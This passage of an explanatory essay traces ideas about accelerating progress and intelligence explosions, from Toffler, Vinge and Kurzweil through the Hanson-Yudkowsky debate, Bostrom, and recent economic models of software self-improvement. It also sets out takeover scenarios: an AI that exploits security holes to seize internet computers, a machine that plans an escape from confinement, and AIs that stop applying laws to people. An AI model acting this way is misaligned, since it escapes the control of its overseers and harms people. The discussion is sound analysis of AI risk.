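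The hour and forty minutes is the better comparison. The missile crisis took as long as it did because ships had to cross an ocean and leaders had to exchange letters, and more inventions per year would not have sped up either. Faster progress would bring more crises in each decade, so officials would have less time for each. Only some technologies, such as faster weapons, would shorten the crises themselves.

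MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields with slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. Like Solomonoff, they expect AI advisers to help people make decisions, but they think human brains and institutional schedules would still delay decisions. They recommend starting early, for instance by building AI tools for negotiation and advice and removing rules that make it needlessly difficult for governments to use them.

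In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in effect answer the worry that people can't adjust fast enough. They distinguish inventing a new AI method from developing products that use it, and both from the slow process by which people and organizations adopt those products. In their view, technology affects society mainly through adoption, so slow adjustment sets the pace and people don't fall behind.

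Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also meant training workers differently and giving them more freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A widely sold program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

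In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improving AI would not change this, because the main obstacles are outside the machine. A program can't get around a hospital's safety rules by redesigning itself. In a footnote, though, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

### Offices and preprints in 2026

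The figures for 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor so far, even though a model outdid human experts at designing AI experiments that year. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026, and the share is rising gradually. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter, 53% of American employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. McKinsey's August report, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

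Companies are slow to adopt AI for reasons familiar from Edison's day. In the OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence*, organizations that help companies adopt AI report that managers are unsure whether it will pay off and underestimate how much of the business they will have to change. Many companies also lack skilled staff or usable data, and some are waiting to see what regulators will do.

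But adoption of AI by a quarter of businesses within about four years of ChatGPT's release is not obviously slow. Adoption also varies widely. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, and at Anthropic it writes most of the code. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the trouble to begin when AI can replace researchers, so firms that do AI research matter more to their argument than the typical business.

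People can feel strain even when adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as an illusion, then changed their minds. In the 1990s, computers were expensive enough that people could put off deciding about the internet for years. New AI features reach everybody at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Even someone who turns down ten new tools in a year has had to make ten decisions. Toffler called this kind of burden "decision stress".

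Scientific publishing gives a clearer case of an institution falling behind. Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before journal review, and volunteer moderators check that each submission belongs there. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap in response to AI and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, *Times Higher Education* reported.

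The cap probably did little because few researchers write more than two papers a month. A team could presumably also divide its submissions among its members. Still, AI has made papers much faster to write without giving the moderators more time, which is a small-scale example of what MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

The flood of papers is weaker evidence that science itself is advancing faster than people can follow. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned that more AI papers don't necessarily mean more progress. They cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields with more papers. If so, the flood slows science down by making good work harder to find. arXiv could ration submissions, though a stricter limit would also delay good papers by productive authors. Institutions that can't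 work faster can often limit how much work they take in, but only if the work has to pass through them.

### Harms that need only one user

Slow adoption protects people from harms that depend on widespread use. AI can't put most accountants out of work while most accounting firms hardly use it, and a biased hiring program does limited damage if few employers have bought it. In such cases the delay gives regulators time to see what is going wrong before the technology becomes entrenched.

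Some dangers from AI don't depend on how many other people or businesses are using it at the time. A terrorist group could use it to design a biological weapon, a criminal could use it to break into computer networks, and a company or government could use a far more capable system than anyone else's to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse include dangers of this kind, along with swarms of armed drones, among the challenges they expect in their compressed decade. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover an army that decides to deploy it quickly.

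Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. They doubt that developers can make models refuse every harmful request, because a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would rely mainly on email filters, secure software and checks on people who order materials for biological weapons. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

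But these defences also have to spread, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account new technology spreads slowly. They note that American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its costs are well known. An attacker needs only one working tool and one unprotected target, while defenders have to protect every target. The attacker's advantage is smallest where a few organizations can act for everybody. A company that makes DNA to order can screen requests on the whole world's behalf, and the maker of a web browser can fix a billion copies within days. A hospital with an outdated computer system, by contrast, remains exposed until it finds the money and staff to replace it.

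## How did later writers change the argument?

After 1990, writers on self-improving machines mostly stopped asking how much change people can cope with. They kept Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines, but argued first about what would make progress speed up, and later about what goals the machines would have.

### A cause and a curve

Vernor Vinge, who had named the singularity in 1983, argued for it at length in a paper for a NASA symposium ten years later. *Technological Singularity* opens with the acceleration of technological progress, which Vinge called the central feature of the century. Two sentences later he gave a cause that still lay in the future, the creation of "entities with greater-than-human intelligence". He thought such minds would make progress much faster and would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". (He called this an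 "exponential runaway", but steps that keep getting shorter suggest something faster than exponential growth.)

Vinge based his argument on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die. People can imagine what would happen instead, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that a machine that ran such imaginary trials much faster than people can would leave them as far behind as they have left other animals.

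Vinge thought that von Neumann, in the conversation Ulam remembered, had only normal progress in mind. Vinge expected that progress without superhuman minds would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This is roughly the future Toffler feared, but Vinge considered it the lesser possibility.

Vinge also described what people would see if no singularity was coming. In that case, improvements in computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. In fact, chip density kept doubling, partly because companies employed far more researchers, a possibility he did not discuss. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and four years of that period remain.

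Vinge thought that linking computers closely to human minds might be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building a separate machine, since people already have the hardest parts of intelligence. This would let some people keep up, but he feared it would create "a rather sinister elite".

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil returned to the idea of general acceleration. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that evolution and then technology had been speeding up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows if the first decade runs at twice that rate, the second at four times, and so on, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total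 is about 14,800 years.

A rate that doubles every ten years grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. Kurzweil argued that computing was growing faster than that, with the growth rate itself rising exponentially, but this kind of growth never becomes infinite either. Its doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series has no limit. The total time would be limited if each doubling took half as long as the one before, since 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on never passes eight.

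Kurzweil's projected growth never reaches infinity, so he had to choose a date for the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he chose 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. A threshold of a million times would have been just as dramatic, and if capacity doubles every year, it would be reached ten years earlier.

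Kurzweil treats artificial intelligence as one stage of accelerating technological change, not as the cause of the whole process. He expected machines to match people by 2029, and people then to merge with them gradually rather than be left behind. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept that date and his date of 2045 for the singularity. The 2029 prediction seemed eccentric in 2005 but no longer does. His broader claim has the same problem as Toffler's, because productivity growth in rich countries slowed after 1973, while computers were improving fastest. His computing curves are much better evidence about computing than about technology in general.

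### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought people were mixing up three different ideas. He separated them in a short essay (2007) for the blog of MIRI, the Berkeley research institute where he works on the dangers of advanced AI.

| School | Basic claim | Bolder claim | Advocates he listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date inventions in advance | Kurzweil, John Smart, "Alvin Toffler(?)" |
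| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future very strange | Nobody can predict what a mind cleverer than their own will do | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Cleverer minds can make minds cleverer still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, so ability surges | Good, Yudkowsky |

He pointed out that the basic claims support one another but the bolder ones conflict. Anyone who extends today's curve for computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is forecasting a period that is supposedly impossible to predict. They are also assuming that progress will continue at the same pace after much faster minds take over the research.

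The distinctions are useful, but none of the three schools includes a claim about whether people can adjust. Solomonoff's paper also doesn't fully fit any of them. He projected the price of computing, modeled how the results would feed back into research, and then asked how the public would react.

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky distinguished the thesis of an intelligence explosion from that of a general economic or technological speedup. An economy might double every few months because companies could copy human-level workers, even if nobody built a mind smarter than a person's. He also doubted that technology would advance at a runaway pace if human brains stayed the same and nothing smarter appeared. In that case, he found it plausible that the 21st century would bring roughly as much change as the 20th, whereas Kurzweil had predicted 20,000 years' worth.

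Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942, to explain what he meant by an explosion. A nuclear reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes.

The output grew so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had been enough to give the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds. Yudkowsky used this to distinguish two cases, not as evidence about AI. He called the case where k is only slightly above 1 an "intelligence combustion", which would be slow enough to give people some chance to react. He reserved "intelligence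 explosion" for a prompt k well above 1.

### One project or the whole economy?

In 2008, Robin Hanson, the economist who had described growth as a series of jumps, debated Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. They argued about whether one group would race ahead of everybody else if machines began to improve themselves, or whether the gains would spread so quickly that nobody got far in front. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a very sudden rise in a machine's ability.

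Hanson thought that within a century the world economy might start growing a hundred or a thousand times faster, after a transition lasting several years. But he did not believe that one machine in one laboratory would cause this alone.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improved tools to itself, use them to make better ones, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, and why an AI project with the same plan was any more believable.

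The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about what computers would become, and he had a skilled team and a head start of many years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements by a large community of makers and users, as well as a few brilliant ideas.

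Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was incomplete, because better software helped the engineers but did not improve their brains, which still did most of the work. He thought science had the same limit, since people apply its methods with much the same brains as the first farmers had. A program that could rewrite all of its own code, he argued, would have no such fixed part. He compared the difference to that between spending the interest on a bond, which gives the same income every year, and using it to buy more bonds, which gives compound growth.

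He also expected a self-improving program either to stall quickly or to take off, since anything in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. The modified version of Solomonoff's equations supports only half of this. Exponential growth in that version does require one exact value of b, but just below that value the runaway takes more than a century, too slow to be called sudden.

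Hanson replied that anyone can get an explosion on paper by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. In a real economy, dozens of factors change together, several of them in loops of this kind, and the total has usually been steady exponential growth. He also argued that history didn't fit Yudkowsky's view. If changes in how people think mattered most, the great accelerations should have followed inventions such as writing and science. But writing did little to bring about farming, and scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution.

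Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was reading too much into his remarks. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect the next such change to cause an acceleration if such changes had not caused the past ones. Yudkowsky's best answer was that no past change had let a mind redesign itself.

Much of the remaining debate depended on what makes a mind capable. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the many particular things it knows. If ability comes mostly from content, which developers can share and sell, nobody gets far ahead. To do so, a lone project would need a long series of deep insights into design. Twenty insights that each doubled the system's power would multiply it about a millionfold, but Hanson thought taking over the world would require more than twenty tenfold increases.

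Yudkowsky thought a mind's architecture mattered more than its computing power. He pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees together do not match one person's intelligence. He would not have feared Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of common sense, even on a computer the size of the Moon. He expected a self-improving machine to take some years to reach the critical point, and then to need two to six factors of ten before it could build molecular machines, rather than all of Hanson's twenty in a week.

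He also described how a slow machine might suddenly become fast. Suppose an AI would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. It then uses security holes to take over poorly defended computers across the internet, which gives it ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the planned improvements would take five years, and every later improvement would also run on the larger system.

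In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project could win if little of its knowledge leaked to its competitors. China was growing faster than Australia because it could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Early humans, by contrast, kept pulling ahead of chimpanzees because none of their genetic improvements reached the chimpanzees. AI projects that keep secrets, or whose designs are too different to share parts, would be like the early humans. If progress became fast enough near the end, a one-week lead could become unbeatable. But he admitted that chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, and that this had moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view.

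Yudkowsky's other reply, which is harder to answer, was that even if no AI gets ahead of the others, AIs as a group might leave people behind, since nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Hanson thought the machines would still respect people's property, because they would rely on the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Yudkowsky thought they could easily agree to keep those laws for themselves and stop applying them to people. Hanson's view seems to assume that machines would find it hard to give themselves and people different legal rights, but human societies have often made such distinctions between groups easily.

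Developments in the 2020s have not entirely vindicated either Hanson or Yudkowsky. Several companies have built models of broadly similar ability from similar designs, and much of that ability comes from the enormous amount of human writing used to train them. This resembles the world Hanson described, with shared designs and plentiful content. But the models learned that content, whereas programmers had typed it in for Cyc. That fits Yudkowsky's view that intelligence is the ability to learn many things rather than a stock of known facts. Their main disagreement was about what happens once machines can do the research without people, and no company has reached that point.

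### An argument without a trend

David Chalmers removed the history from the argument. He distinguished human-level machines (AI), machines cleverer than any person (AI+), and machines as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse (AI++). His 2010 argument, set out in *Intelligence explosion*, runs as follows.

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
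3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to make other intelligent beings, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. For the first premise, Chalmers argued that blind evolution had produced human intelligence, so people should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how they do it. If they use a method they can extend, such as a learning program that improves with more computing power, they can use it to go beyond the human level. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot extend that method to produce geniuses.

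The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent designers can design correspondingly more intelligent successors. Weizenbaum had objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity, and Chalmers tried to avoid doing so. He needed only some ability that helps a machine make successors with more of that ability, and that tends to bring other important abilities with it.

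None of these premises depends on a curve of accelerating progress, so the argument would still stand if computers stopped getting cheaper or if Toffler had been wrong about every trend he described. But it implies very little about pace. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. If the move from AI to AI+ took thirty years, people might find it no harder to adjust to than the car.

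In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist whose theory of an ideal intelligent agent builds on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, compared how an intelligence explosion would look to people outside it and to the minds taking part. He imagined a society of minds living in a simulated world inside computers. If engineers double the speed of the computers, the minds and their clocks both run twice as fast, so the inhabitants notice nothing unless they look at the outside world, which appears to have slowed down. Outsiders find the society increasingly hard to follow. They may not even recognize its messages as messages, because efficiently compressed data looks like random noise.

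In a simulated world running at a million times human speed, more than 2,700 years would pass during one day outside. Its inhabitants could hold as many public debates as they liked before making a decision. What Toffler called future shock would therefore depend on a person's speed relative to their surroundings, and the people most exposed to it would be those who deal with both worlds, such as an official regulating the simulated one.

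In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked for the conditions that decide how fast the rise would be. He wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, and each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next.

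Suppose that past the crossover the effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in step with I, the two cancel and the system improves by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², which gives the hyperbolic growth of Solomonoff's model.

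Bostrom's fraction is difficult to apply because intelligence has no agreed unit. Yudkowsky mentions that multiplying a chess program's computing power by a fixed factor adds roughly a fixed number of points to its rating. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produces roughly linear growth in rating, and an observer using one scale could find recalcitrance falling while an observer using the other found it constant. The fraction is a good way to sort arguments about speed, but it cannot settle them without a specified measure of intelligence.

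Bostrom expected recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to be low around the human level. For example, a program that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb whole libraries, and its owners could buy it more hardware. He thought the rise from human level to superintelligence was more likely to take hours, months or a few years than decades. He recognized that governments would have time to pass laws and train experts if it took decades, but that a rise over days would be finished before most people had heard of it.

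### Who had read whom?

Good is the only early writer whom nearly all these authors cite. Vinge quoted Good's paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine in 1993, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom later quoted it too. Kurzweil credited Good, von Neumann and Vinge in 2005.

Chalmers credited Solomonoff with the speed explosion, but *Technological Singularity* lists neither Solomonoff's paper nor *Future Shock* among its references. Yudkowsky's 2013 report doesn't list them either, although it quotes Sandberg's survey of growth models, which describes Solomonoff's equations. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* already contained the speed explosion. This doesn't show that he had read Solomonoff, because anyone who combines a fixed doubling time for computers with computers that do the designing will arrive at the same idea.

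There is even less evidence that they had read Toffler. Yudkowsky's question mark in 2007 suggests that he knew Toffler's reputation but wasn't sure how to classify him. In 1999 he had proposed a scale of "future shock levels", from 0 for people comfortable with the technology of the day to 4 for those who could calmly discuss the singularity. By then the phrase "future shock" was ordinary English, and people could use it without having read the book. His scale also measured how people react to ideas about the future, whereas Toffler wrote about people suffering from changes that were already happening.

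### From shock to goals

Vinge already treated control as the main problem in his 1993 paper. He thought people could not keep a superhuman machine confined, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than they do would have, in effect, years to plan an escape. He also thought that building strict rules into the machine would not work, because the rules would make it less capable and competitors would build the unrestricted version.

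Yudkowsky made the machine's goals the central question because of how fast it might improve. If an AI can improve faster than people can react, they will have no chance to correct it, so its initial goals may decide everything that follows. Yudkowsky also argued that a very intelligent machine can have almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips. Whatever its goal, it will usually have reason to acquire more matter and energy, and it may take them from people without any ill will. He further argued that human values are too complicated for an instruction such as "make people happy" to capture. Getting nine-tenths of them right may not help much, just as dialling nine out of ten digits correctly does not reach someone similar to the person you wanted.

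If people knew a superhuman machine's goal, they would know something important about the future even if they could not follow the machine's steps. This partly answers Vinge's claim that nobody can predict a superior mind. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could predict that it would try to win and would probably succeed, even though they could not predict its moves. Bostrom devoted much of *Superintelligence* to how to choose a superhuman machine's goal and make sure the machine has it.

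This version left out people's stress and confusion. Toffler's readers suffered because they lived through rapid change year after year. In a takeoff lasting a week, nobody would have time to develop future shock, and no public assembly could meet. Yudkowsky also set aside how society might respond. He wanted to stop people from arguing that an explosion does not matter because regulators would prevent it, and then that weak regulators do not matter because an explosion is impossible. That was a sensible way to study how fast a machine might improve, but it did not consider the institutions that a slower rise would depend on.

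The older worry returned when more writers began to expect a rise lasting years, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade (2025). In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published the same year, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control gradually, without any machine seizing it, a kind of change Winner had called "drift". Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, that need weakens, and people may lose influence even if every system does what its owner asks.

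In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised a plainer version of the old worry in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that AI was moving much faster than earlier technologies that had replaced workers, and that people would find it hard to adapt to changes in their jobs and to look for new ones. Much of the essay is also about the newer worries of machines with bad goals and people with bad intentions.

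*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes future shock among AI researchers. In its account of June 2027, AI systems do most of the research at the leading company, and the best human researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress. They are burning themselves out working longer and longer hours to keep up, because they believe these are the last months in which their work will matter.

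## Do today's growth models support a runaway loop?

*AI 2027* assumes that research by machines would keep speeding up further research by machines. Economists study that assumption with an "idea production function", an equation for how fast research adds to knowledge. Much of the current work builds on the version that Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put forward in 2017. With human researchers only, it is

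dA/dt = S·A^φ.

A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, and φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers raises technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, they add the same amount every year, and if it is below 0, they add less each year. Whenever φ is below 1, percentage growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in practice.

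Aghion and colleagues then divided research into many tasks and let machines take over some of them. If machines take over a fifth of the tasks and then stop, people can concentrate on the rest. Research speeds up for a while, but the long-run growth rate stays the same if φ is below 1. If machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks every year, the same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a growing workforce. Growth is then permanently faster, but it doesn't accelerate without limit.

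If machines do all the research, their number, K, replaces S:

dA/dt = K·A^φ.

Better technology raises output, and output pays for more machines. This is the modified version of Solomonoff's model in different notation, with φ equal to 1 − b. Technology therefore reaches infinity at a finite date if φ is above 0, which means b is below 1. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date.

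### One task left over

All of this changes if even one essential task still needs a person. How much depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At σ = 0, researchers must do the tasks in fixed proportions.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a formula for the most that research could speed up if machines did 90% of research tasks instantly and for free. The limit is 10 times at σ = 0, 100 times at σ = 0.5, and about 370 times at σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli prefers. There is no limit at σ = 1 or above.

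So a remaining human task rules out an infinite speedup for any σ below 1, but it may still allow an enormous one. The choice of σ can also determine in advance whether a model produces explosive growth. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating only 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. The model sets σ to 1, which assumes that slow human tasks never hold back the rest. The article acknowledges this assumption and adds that automation might outpace such bottlenecks if it spread to new tasks fast enough.

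Aghion and colleagues also found an explosion at σ = 1 with only half the tasks automated, provided that ideas raise output strongly enough. (Their original proof contained a mistake. Charles Jones's corrected copy credits the economist Phil Trammell with finding and fixing it, and links to another proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

Full automation would not guarantee an explosion either, because ideas might still get harder to find. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this. One is that people have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, though a machine that can take in far more of the literature might escape this burden. The other is that the easy ideas are found first, which would slow a machine down too.

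### A loop inside software

Solomonoff's machines had to buy more computers. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether progress could run away on a fixed stock of computers. The report starts at the point where AI can do every job in AI research. If better software then halves the computing power that each automated researcher needs, the same computers can run twice as many of these researchers.

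Whether the loop speeds up depends on r, the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Software has doubled in quality when a given number of AI researchers produces as much research as twice that number did before.

Each doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. At r = 2 that factor is 0.71. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about eight and a half months, the third takes six, and the infinite series of doublings ends after 3.4 years.

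| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Infinity reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 1,023 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 53 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Never |
| 1.07 | 0.96 times as long | 8.2 years | After about 23 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 years | After 9.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years | After 3.4 years |

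This r is the same as 1/b in Solomonoff's modified equations, so the threshold is again 1. But crossing it would not abruptly change people's lives. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, take 10 years at r = 1 and 8.2 years at r = 1.07.

The length of the first doubling can matter more. Eth and Davidson suggest it might be a month, because so many AI researchers would start work at once. Even at r = 0.7, software would then improve about thirtyfold in the first year before slowing down. They thought the leading AI systems were already improving roughly that fast, counting gains from growing hardware, but this growth would start from machines that can already do AI research by themselves. Even a loop that eventually slows down could be hard to keep up with for a year or two.

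### What is r?

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For image recognition, the research group Epoch found that the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. It measured research effort by counting the different authors who had published on the subject, and estimated r at 1.4.

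In October 2026, Tadepalli made a similar calculation for recent AI. Efficiency had been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. The table also includes estimates from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and 2025 estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Tadepalli reports.

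| Estimate | Based on | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, 2024 | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Epoch, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields | No single figure | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
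| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that it draws heavily on the same 2024 study as Eth and Davidson's report, so the agreement between the two is weak evidence.

Staff numbers are a crude measure of research effort, because AI companies also hire salespeople and lawyers. If effort grew 1.9-fold a year, the low end of Tadepalli's range, r rises to 1.4. If it grew 3.2-fold, the high end, r falls to 0.8.

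The efficiency figures are worse, since the highest of the four estimates Tadepalli combined is 13 times the lowest. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular inventions. The researchers accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but found that only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that help large models much more than small ones, so it depended on companies having ever more computing power. Counting only the scale-independent part would make r about 0.1, and a loop on fixed hardware would die out almost at once. This is probably too pessimistic, since AI researchers would begin with today's very large computers and could look for methods that suit them. Still, the answer depends heavily on what counts as an improvement in software.

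### More copies or better ones?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that these models do not describe an intelligence explosion. In them, the machines become cheaper to run and therefore more numerous, but no more able individually. He calls this a "labour explosion" and notes that Solomonoff took the same approach in 1985. He regards the result as a lower limit, because the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent.

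More copies may be a poor substitute for better ones. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

For a runaway, Tadepalli therefore requires that the cost of running AI fall fast enough and that AI take over new research tasks fast enough. To measure the second, he used METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that AI can complete in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

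This gives a return of 3.45, well above the 1 needed to meet the second requirement. But the calculation relies on 96 test tasks being representative of all AI research. At 60% per doubling, two years of progress would let AI take over more than 99% of the remaining work, which is hard to reconcile with what researchers at Anthropic told METR.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and 49% of them ended in a runaway. He warns that this does not mean a runaway has a 49% chance of happening, because he chose the inputs to cover the published estimates. The cost of running AI was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, so better measurements of that cost would do more to settle the question than any other data.

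### Experiments need computers

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the number of researchers doubles while the number of computers stays the same, each researcher can run only half as many experiments. That demand for computing power is already large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model, and only 10% went into final training runs.

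The objection is strongest if thinking cannot replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats research effort as a combination of researchers and experimental computing. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can do only a limited amount of useful research with a fixed stock of computers. A runaway would then require φ to be above 1, meaning each discovery makes later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce a runaway without any AI.

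Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' past spending, but according to Cunningham and colleagues the results were inconclusive. The elasticity is hard to estimate partly because nobody has tried giving a company a hundred times as many researchers without adding computers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

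Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If a model that once needed a data centre can be trained on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can experiment on it. They also think AI researchers could learn more from small tests. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Careful researchers could catch mistakes before a test begins, stop unpromising tests early, and work on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions for existing models.

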